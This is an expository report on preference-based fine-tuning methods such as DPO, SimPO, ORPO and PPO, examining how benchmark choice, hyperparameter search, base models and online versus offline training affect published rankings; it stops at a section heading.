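# How reliable are comparisons between preference-based fine-tuning methods?

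## Preference-based fine-tuning and how its results are scored

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually apply it after the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Researchers have published dozens of methods since 2023, and a paper that introduces one nearly always ranks it against older ones, often based on differences of a few percentage points on automatic tests. How reliable such a ranking is depends on how the methods change a model and how the tests score free-form answers.

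### From a pretrained model to a preference pair

A pretrained model has learnt to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, so it continues a prompt but doesn't necessarily answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences, giving the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

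After pretraining, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer. The loss falls as this probability rises. SFT works token by token and shows the model only what to write, whereas preference tuning compares whole answers and also shows the model an answer to avoid.

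Preference-based fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, a prompt might ask who was president in 2006. The chosen answer names Bush and gives the dates, while the rejected answer names Bush but then digresses into Florida and gambling law. Both are correct, so the model learns a manner of answering from the pair. In the classic procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, a 2026 lecture on these methods, a strong language model now does most of the picking.

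Papers use "base model" loosely. In this report, it means the model a method starts from. That model may be only pretrained, or it may already be instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions by SFT, and sometimes by preference tuning as well).

### What DPO does with the pair

The older way to use such pairs has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$, on the assumption that score differences determine preferences:

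$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used in the scoring. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β (beta) for drifting from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model.

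Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one training stage can replace both. The best possible model under that objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to 1. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the model itself, as $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

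$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. In an invented example for the Bush pair, the chosen answer is 20 tokens long and the rejected one 40, and their log-probabilities under the reference model are −20 and −50. At the first step the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Some steps later, the model in training gives log-probabilities of −18 and −52. The log-ratios are now 2 and −2, a difference of 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.513$. The pair's weight in the next update has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40, because DPO puts more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

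The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities had moved to −23 and −57, the loss would also be 0.513, even though the good answer would be less likely than at the start. Lambert's lecture describes the same drop in the good answer's probability in a real run on the small model Olmo 1B.

The setting β multiplies the gap. The larger β is, the less the model's probabilities have to shift to reach a low loss, and the closer the model stays to the reference.

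### SimPO and the other methods

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and divided each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, written $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The extra term γ (gamma) is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. On the Bush pair, the chosen answer averages −18/20 = −0.9 per token and the rejected one −52/40 = −1.3. The gap is 0.4, a tenth of DPO's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8 - 1) = 0.798$.

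SimPO averages over tokens where DPO sums, so its gaps are much smaller and it needs a larger β. Meng and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. Either method would train badly with a β from the other's range. With β = 2, DPO's gap of 4 would become 8 and the loss on the Bush pair would be only 0.0003, so the model would learn almost nothing more from that pair. With β = 0.1, SimPO's gap would shrink to 0.04, which is tiny compared with a margin of 1. Two runs that both use DPO may also need different scales, because some developers now use a length-normalised version. Lambert gives the example of LFM2, a model family from Liquid AI.

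Most of the other common methods also alter the loss and keep the fixed dataset:

- **IPO** (Identity Preference Optimization) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error. It pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, so that the model gains nothing by widening it for ever.
- **KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs no pairs. It learns from single answers that carry a label of good or bad.
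- **ORPO** (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) adds a preference term to the SFT loss, comparing the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two answers. It has no reference model and can start straight from a pretrained one.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard algorithm for the older two-stage route, instead uses new answers that the model generates throughout training. A reward model scores these answers, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also samples and scores answers, but it generates several for each prompt and rates each against the rest of its group. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, accordingly class PPO and GRPO as online and the others as offline. Comparing DPO with PPO therefore changes both the training data and the loss.

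Offline methods remain in use. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among models trained with DPO or a related method, but describes DPO as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

### Three chat benchmarks

Papers on these methods mostly report three chat benchmarks, tests in which a language model judges open-ended answers. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, a software library that runs all three, list the original settings:

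| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | the same GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | none in the usual mode | GPT-4 | average grade from 1 to 10 |

A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to the opponent's. AlpacaEval 2 instead takes the judge's probability of preferring the tested model on each prompt and averages those probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A model compared with itself scores 50%. Because judges tend to reward length, the length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

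The prompts in AlpacaEval 2 resemble what people typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. Arena-Hard is meant to be harder. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo rate 200,000 user prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topic clusters. The judge model writes its own solution to each prompt before comparing two answers on a five-point scale. It judges every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgements per model, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts these into a win rate.

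MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave each question a follow-up. For instance, after writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, the model must rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Papers usually report single-answer grading, in which the judge sees one model's answers and gives a mark. Zheng and colleagues warned that this method can miss subtle differences between two models.

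A score on any of these benchmarks depends on the opponent and the judge, and the opponents are now outdated. Lushtaku and colleagues used a newer judge, Gemma 4 31B, to test Qwen3.5-9B, a small model by current standards. It beat the old GPT-4 opponent on Arena-Hard v0.1 81% of the time, but scored 50% on version 2.0, which has 750 prompts and stronger opponents. Olmo-3-7B's score fell from 51% to 13% between the two versions. An "Arena-Hard score" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the version.

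### Elo gaps as win probabilities

Some results come as Elo ratings, a scale from chess. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a lead of $d$ points means an expected win probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

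A lead of 295 points means winning 84.5% of votes, and a lead of 176 points means winning a little over 73%. A lead of 10 points, which can separate adjacent entries on a leaderboard, means winning 51.4%.

The standard Elo formula uses base 10, so a 400-point lead corresponds to a 91% win probability. A conversion table in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses $e$ instead and gives 73%. The two bases are easy to confuse because a Bradley-Terry fit produces strengths on a natural-log scale, which must be multiplied by 400/ln 10, about 174, to get Elo points.

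### A typical results table

Results usually appear in a table with one row per method, one column per benchmark and one block per base model. These figures come from the main results of Meng and colleagues, who also tested four other methods and two other base models. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 assigned the MT-Bench grades.

| Method | Mistral 7B after SFT: LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Llama 3 8B Instruct: LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
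|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 8.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 40.3 | 32.6 | 8.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 8.3 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 33.1 | 26.4 | 8.2 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 44.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 |

Each of these win rates is against a GPT-4 model, so readers have to infer how the methods compare with each other. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, SimPO's lead over DPO on Mistral (21.5% against 15.1%) would equal about 75 Elo points, and SimPO would win about 61% of direct comparisons. Its lead on Llama (44.7% against 40.3%) would equal about 31 points, or 54 to 55% of direct comparisons. The inference is shaky because judges' verdicts need not be transitive: A can beat B, and B beat C, without A beating C. Lushtaku and colleagues list this among the drawbacks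 of using a single fixed opponent.

The two blocks also differ in their preference data, not only in their base model. For Mistral, Meng and colleagues ran SFT on a pretrained model themselves and then used the existing answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For Llama, they used Meta's instruction-tuned release to generate five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then used PairRM, a small ranking model, to pick the best and worst as the pair. They could not tell whether Meta's release had already gone through preference training. If a gap between methods changes from one block to the other, the base model, the preference data or both could be the cause.

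Each score in the table also depends on the learning rate and β chosen for each method, the number of training seeds (how many times a run is repeated with different random numbers), and the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's answers. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 with the Mistral model in the table and 0.9 with Llama. They chose the Llama value by trying five temperatures on a DPO model, then kept it for every method. On Arena-Hard, they turned random sampling off.

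How methods rank can depend on which benchmarks are reported. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues also report scores on GSM8K, a static benchmark (one with fixed correct answers) of school maths problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 68.7% of them before preference tuning, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. ORPO scored lowest of the five methods on AlpacaEval 2 with this base model, but its GSM8K score fell the least, to 64.6%.

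## Stating what the comparison is meant to show

A results table like the one in the SimPO paper can support several conclusions, and authors often draw a narrow one in the results section and a broader one in the abstract. For two methods A and B, there are four claims to keep apart:

- Preference tuning beats SFT alone. A fair test needs an SFT model that had a comparable chance to improve, for instance from the same number of training examples.
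- Loss A beats loss B under one recipe. The starting model, data, learning rate and number of steps stay the same, and only the loss changes (along with settings such as β, which have a different scale in each loss).
- A's best recipe beats B's best recipe. Researchers tune each method separately, within some budget of runs or computing time.
- A beats B on base models in general. This includes models that nobody has tested, so it requires some idea of how much the gap varies from one model to the next.

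Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others. A can beat B at a learning rate that happens to suit A, then lose once B's learning rate is chosen separately. A can also win on a Llama model after careful tuning and lose on a Qwen model.

### Preference tuning against SFT alone

The claim that a method "beats SFT alone" can mean either that preference tuning improves a model that has already had SFT, or that preference pairs are a better use of a fixed data budget than more SFT examples.

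Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested whether DPO improves an existing SFT model. They took Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets separately, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8. The best dataset, a version of UltraFeedback, raised this to 61.0, but three of the 14 lowered it. Training on Chatbot Arena votes gave the lowest average, 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

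Those DPO models had seen data that the SFT model had not. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) instead fixed the total number of examples, up to 20,000, and split it between SFT examples and preference pairs. Their main runs used pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on four tasks. Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more data, a mixture did best, often one with more pairs than SFT examples.

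Skipping SFT worked badly for maths. The pretrained model often gave answers without working, and DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting behaviour. When Raghavendra and colleagues gave even a tenth of the budget to SFT, the model learned the step-by-step format and results on tests such as GSM8K improved by 15 to 20%. The same number of examples can also cost different amounts. For their synthetic maths data, an SFT example cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011, so the same money would buy about twice as many labels.

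The ranking of methods can also depend on model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that SFT scored higher than DPO on GSM8K for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but lower at 7 billion.

### DPO against PPO, 2023 to 2024

The argument over DPO and PPO began with the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues trained both methods from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which was PPO's best setting. The researchers had barely tuned DPO's β parameter, so DPO might have done better with more tuning. But they tested one implementation of PPO, which has many more settings than DPO that can be chosen badly.

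Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that PPO had done worse in comparisons because researchers ran it badly. They also gave a theoretical reason to distrust DPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair marks the first answer as better than the second. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between those two answers, so a model can minimise it by giving the second answer a probability of 0. The loss doesn't determine where the freed probability goes, so a model with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has a perfect loss even though it mostly produces an answer that no one judged. PPO rules this out because it penalises drift from the reference model.

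The example shows an outcome that DPO's loss permits, but not how often real training reaches it. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues did see DPO raise the probability of an unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

Their tuning results are more striking. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they started from a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model after SFT. They counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests. The figures below are for the easiest of three difficulty levels.

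| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, first version | 18.0% |
| + rescaling the training signal within each batch | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + a reference model that slowly follows the trained one | 44.4% |

DPO would have beaten the first version of PPO by 16 points, but it lost to the last version by 10. Both results are correct for the recipes compared, but we can't tell from either which method is better at its best, because DPO was tuned less. Xu and colleagues varied DPO's batch size and tried generating new pairs between rounds, but used only one learning rate. In a separate check, varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference.

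The gap was smaller on dialogue. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts from two models based on Llama 2 7B, and preferred PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Coin tosses would split the 72 decided cases at least that unevenly about one time in five. The abstract says that PPO can surpass the other methods "in all cases". But in the paper's own tables, plain SFT solved slightly more APPS problems than PPO at every difficulty level with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama.

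Ivison and colleagues came closer to comparing DPO and PPO under one recipe. They started both from Tülu 2 13B and trained them on the same preference data, using five datasets in turn. PPO's average score was higher every time, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. Differences on individual skills were larger and went in both directions. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

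Several details make that average gap of 0.7 look fragile. For the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback, the main table lists 62.2 and an appendix lists 61.7, a difference of 0.5. The choice of dataset also mattered far more than the algorithm, with DPO's score ranging from 54.7 to 61.0 across the same five datasets. PPO also used much more computing time on equal data. On UltraFeedback, it took three days plus ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

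PPO's lead grows when each method uses its best recipe, because PPO can use resources that offline DPO cannot. Ivison and colleagues raised PPO's score to 62.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, while their best DPO model scored 61.0. Whether this comparison is fair depends on whether the reader has the computing power to train and run such a reward model.

### Seventeen algorithms on one base model

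*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, reversed the order. It compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had already had SFT for each task, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. For each algorithm they searched over three settings, usually with three values each.

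Their top group contained DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (an older, simpler relative of PPO) and Best-of-N cloning, which trains a model to imitate the best of several answers it has generated. PPO wasn't in it. Against the SFT model, DPO won 62 to 69% of comparisons, depending on the task and the scoring model, while PPO won 54 to 59%.

The search was broad but did not explore each method in depth. For PPO, it covered the learning rate, the strength of the penalty for drift and the sampling temperature. It didn't cover batch size or a moving reference model, which were two of the three changes that had made PPO work well for Xu and colleagues. In all three training settings, DPO's best learning rate was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller one might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on a single algorithm might yield better performance than their survey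 did.

The measurements were also coarse. The win rates rest on 200 prompts, which leaves a margin of about 7 points either way on a score near 60%, and on a judge that Spangher and colleagues rated as 70% accurate. If such a judge errs at random, a model with a true win rate of $p$ gets an expected score of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

A true gap of 10 points between two methods would then appear as 4, and even a model whose answers were always better would score only 70%. GRPO scored 75% on summaries, above that limit. This could be luck, or these pairs may have been easier to judge than those used to calculate the 70% figure, or the judge's errors may have favoured GRPO's style. The ranking within the top group therefore deserves little weight.

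IPO's place in that group is odd in any case. On summaries, it won 66 or 69% of comparisons, depending on the scoring model. On conversations, it won 48 or 51%, no better than the SFT model it started from, while DPO won 67 or 69%. Anyone using this study to choose between DPO and IPO would need to know which task they cared about.

### One name for several methods

Spangher and colleagues also changed DPO from the version that Rafailov and colleagues had introduced. They kept the loss but ran the method online, collecting new preferences on the model's own answers throughout training instead of using a fixed dataset.

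Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this matters. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored its answers with one reward model. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training, while in online DPO the current model wrote new ones at every step. They also tested intermediate versions that updated the answer-writing model every few steps, and ran GRPO online for comparison.

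| Method | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 |
| GRPO (online) | 75.2 |

Going from offline to online DPO added 30 points, while going from online GRPO to online DPO added 8. The smaller lead reversed on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where GRPO scored 54.3, online DPO 50.4, and offline DPO 38.2. So on this base model, the label "DPO" covers two procedures whose results differ far more from each other than online DPO's differ from GRPO's.

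Any advantage PPO has over offline DPO may come partly or entirely from training on answers generated during training. To test the loss alone, a researcher has to compare two offline methods on the same preference pairs, or two online methods with the same reward model and the same schedule for generating answers.

### How much the verdicts conflict

All four studies of DPO and PPO used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two answers. Readers can therefore compare the studies' results on the same source of preferences.

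| Study | Starting model | Form of DPO | Result on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | offline | DPO beat the dataset's preferred answers; a public PPO model did not beat pretrained Pythia |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | offline | PPO preferred on 42 prompts, DPO on 30 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | offline | PPO 57.9, DPO 57.8, averaged over 11 benchmarks |
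| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | online | DPO won 67 to 69% against SFT, PPO 57 to 59% |

Stated exactly, these four results barely contradict each other and can all be true, although as answers to "which is better, DPO or PPO?" they count as two wins for DPO, one for PPO and a tie. In their dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues used a PPO model they had downloaded, not trained themselves. Xu and colleagues compared a heavily improved PPO with a lightly tuned DPO. Spangher and colleagues tested a different kind of DPO against a PPO without a search over batch size.

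Xu and colleagues also tested an iterative DPO that generated new answers between rounds, which is closer to the online version. GPT-4 still preferred PPO on 36 prompts to 28, with 36 ties, and this disagreement between the two studies is harder to explain. The margin is small, and the studies differ in base model, reward model, judge and PPO settings, so nobody can tell from the published results which of these reversed the order.

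The claim about base models in general has the least support. Ivison and colleagues warn that their results may vary on very different model families, and Spangher and colleagues list Gemini and Llama models as future work. Xu and colleagues used several models, but all came from the Llama family.

### A score model with an interaction term

A simple formula shows what testing on more base models can reveal. Let $s_{m,b}$ be the score of method $m$ on base model $b$:

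$$s_{m,b} = M_m + B_b + I_{m,b} + \varepsilon_{m,b}$$

$M_m$ is the method's average contribution and $B_b$ is the base model's. The interaction $I_{m,b}$ is whatever extra benefit or harm this method brings on this base model in particular. The last term, $\varepsilon_{m,b}$, is noise from sources such as the choice of prompts and the training seed. Subtracting B's score from A's on the same base model gives

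$$s_{A,b} - s_{B,b} = (M_A - M_B) + (I_{A,b} - I_{B,b}) + (\varepsilon_{A,b} - \varepsilon_{B,b})$$

A comparison needs to apply both methods to the same base model so that the model's own contribution cancels, but the interaction between method and base model remains. If that interaction is large, even a precise measurement of the gap on one base model is a poor guide to the gap on another. The same formula works with prompt sets or judges in place of base models.

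Xu and colleagues provide a real example. They ran both methods on APPS from a pretrained Code Llama 13B and again from the same model after SFT, and averaged the share of problems solved:

| Starting model | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.24% | 13.8% | 13.6 points |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% | 2.3 points |

The gap between PPO and DPO shrank by 11.3 points when the starting model changed. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that DPO fails at programming, whereas the second row shows a modest lead for PPO. Each cell has only one result, so some of the change could be noise, but the study's theory predicts a change in this direction. DPO should be hurt more when the preference data look unlike anything the starting model would write, and SFT had brought the model closer to those data.

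An explanation like this is more useful than another row in the table, because readers can use it to predict which untested base models will show a large gap. Lambert similarly conjectures that, in current practice, DPO works well on models trained on data from many teacher models and may help less after a cleaner training recipe.

Without such an explanation, a general claim has to rest on the spread of the gaps. Suppose A leads B by 4 points on one base model and by 1 on another, and trails by 2 on a third. The mean lead is 1 point. The gaps differ from that mean by 3, 0 and −3, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt{18/2} = 3$ and the standard error of the mean is $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. With three values there are two degrees of freedom, so the 95% multiplier is 4.30 rather than the usual 1.96. The 95% interval for the mean lead is therefore 1 ± 7.5 points, or −6.5 to 8.5.

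This result describes those three models but is weak evidence about others. On a typical base model, A might be 8 points better or 6 points worse. If the three gaps really are 4, 1 and −2, more prompts or training seeds would not help much, because the gap itself varies with the base model. Testing more base models would help. If the standard deviation stayed at 3, ten models would narrow the interval to about ±2.1, and it would take 38 models to distinguish a mean lead of 1 point from zero. Even this assumes that the tested models are a random sample of the ones the reader cares about, but researchers usually pick popular open models that fit on their machines.

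Pooling the prompts from all three tests would give a much narrower interval, but for a different quantity, A's average lead across those three models.

The same calculation on Ivison and colleagues' five datasets gives PPO a mean lead of 0.7 points, plus or minus 0.6. This is some evidence that PPO would also lead on other preference datasets if the starting model is Tülu 2 13B. The calculation can't be extended to other starting models, because variation between models can't be estimated from only one.

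## Giving every method a fair training run

If researchers try 24 combinations of learning rate and β for their own method and only two for an older one, the older method may lose only because they didn't try the settings that suit it. This can happen without bad faith, because people who develop a method run it for months and learn how to set it up, but may run the baseline for the first time when they write the comparison.

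A longer search also raises a method's best score by luck. Suppose two methods have a true score of 25 at every setting, and each measurement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of two runs then averages 25.56, and the best of 24 averages 26.95. In a table of best runs, the method with the longer search would lead by about 1.4 points, although the two are equally good.

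### How much DPO's settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used only DPO and varied its learning rate and β to see how far settings alone can change a result. They gave the same SFT to pretrained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs with 10 to 18 combinations of settings per size, and scored the resulting models on four chat benchmarks and seven static ones.

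At 4 billion parameters, 16 of these combinations form a grid, with learning rates from 1 to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.08. The best and worst differed by about 295 Elo points, while DPO's whole gain over the SFT model was 176 points. The worst settings left the model weaker than the SFT model it started from. If the 176 points are the best setting's gain, the worst setting was about 119 points below SFT and would win about a third of comparisons with it. Someone who tried only that setting would conclude that preference tuning makes models worse.

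The gaps between methods in published tables are often smaller than this. SimPO's leads over DPO in the SimPO paper convert to about 75 and 31 Elo points. The judges and opponents differed, so the scales don't match exactly, but a poor choice of settings could easily hide or create leads of this size.

Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with only one seed, so an unknown part of the 295 points is due to chance. Noise from separate runs probably doesn't explain most of the pattern, because the rankings of nine shared settings by chat score correlated at 0.48 to 0.82 across the 4B, 8B and 14B models. But with one seed per setting, we can't tell which of two neighbouring settings is better.

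### What equal treatment could mean

Giving every method the same β makes a comparison unfair, because the methods use β on different scales. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight offline methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The best β was 0.003 for DPO, 0.5 for ORPO, 1.0 for SimPO and 0.0003 for two less common methods. The best learning rates were closer together, between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Sharing a learning rate is therefore a smaller mistake than sharing β, but it still favours whichever method the shared value suits.

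A better rule gives each method the same search budget. The ranking can then depend on the size of the budget. In an invented example, method A scores 30, 22, 20 and 18 at four settings, and method B scores 27, 26, 26 and 25. Someone who tries a few of these at random and keeps the best can expect the following scores:

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 22.5 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
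| Method B | 26.0 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 27.0 |

B is the better choice for anyone who can do only one or two runs, and A is better for anyone who can do three or four. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the last column.

Counting runs can also understate how much computing a method needs. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched settings for every method they compared "to ensure fairness". But their own method first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses that model as the reference while training the original starting model with DPO. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points on average. Because the method uses two rounds of training, a fair comparison on computing time would also give the baseline a second pass through the data or more settings to try.

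Pan and colleagues first fixed the learning rate while choosing β (or SimPO's γ), then fixed that value and chose the learning rate. With five values of each, this takes about ten runs instead of the 25 in a full grid. But it can miss the best combination because the two settings interact. A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference before the loss flattens out, and a larger learning rate gets it there faster.

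The remaining option is to compare each method at its best settings. This is the right comparison for a developer with plenty of computing power, but researchers can only identify the best of the settings they tried. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, five of the eight methods did best at the highest or lowest learning rate tested, so a wider range might have improved their results.

The SimPO paper illustrates the same problem. Its search for DPO covered β values from 0.01 to 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, found that DPO worked best with β at 0.005, half the smallest value in that search. Part of SimPO's six-point lead over DPO on Mistral may therefore come from the range of the search. Measuring how much would require rerunning the original recipe with a smaller β.

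### Moving ORPO's SFT into its own stage

Methods can also differ in their number of training stages. DPO normally follows an SFT stage, while ORPO's loss includes SFT. Comparing the published versions therefore varies both the preference loss and the training schedule.

Gorbatovski and colleagues removed this difference by putting every method through the same two stages, SFT and then preference tuning on fixed pairs. They did this for ORPO and for ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), a close relative that also combines the stages. Algebra gave them a reason to expect an improvement. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities, averaged per token by taking a geometric mean. ORPO's preference term, which compares the odds of the two answers, can be rewritten as

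$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

The first part of ORPO's preference loss is the SFT loss per token. ORPO's separate SFT term therefore pushes up the probability of the preferred response a second time, and might be unnecessary once the model has had SFT.

The test used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and took both the SFT examples and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, so the two-stage versions saw no extra data. The one-stage versions could train for two passes through the data, to match the two-stage versions' one pass of SFT and one of preference tuning.

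| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, one stage from the pretrained model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after SFT, SFT term kept in the loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO after SFT, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT, one stage from the pretrained model | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT after SFT, SFT term kept in the loss | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| ASFT after SFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 10.6 |
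| DPO after SFT | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after it was given a separate SFT stage and the SFT term was removed from its loss, which raised its score from 14.8 to 24.1. With the SFT stage but the term still in the loss, it scored only 13.4. A comparison using the published version of ORPO would have put DPO 8.6 points ahead, and a reader might have credited DPO's loss for the gap. On Arena-Hard, the revised ORPO was still 2.2 points behind DPO, although the error margins overlapped. ASFT improved much less and stayed well behind DPO, so the change of schedule didn't make all the losses equal.

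The extra stage may not need much data. In a separate experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues used between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, for SFT. With around 10% of it, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With 1 to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the others, but this part of the ranking is less certain because the researchers tuned every method's settings on models with full SFT and didn't retune them for the smaller amounts.

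### Adding β to ORPO

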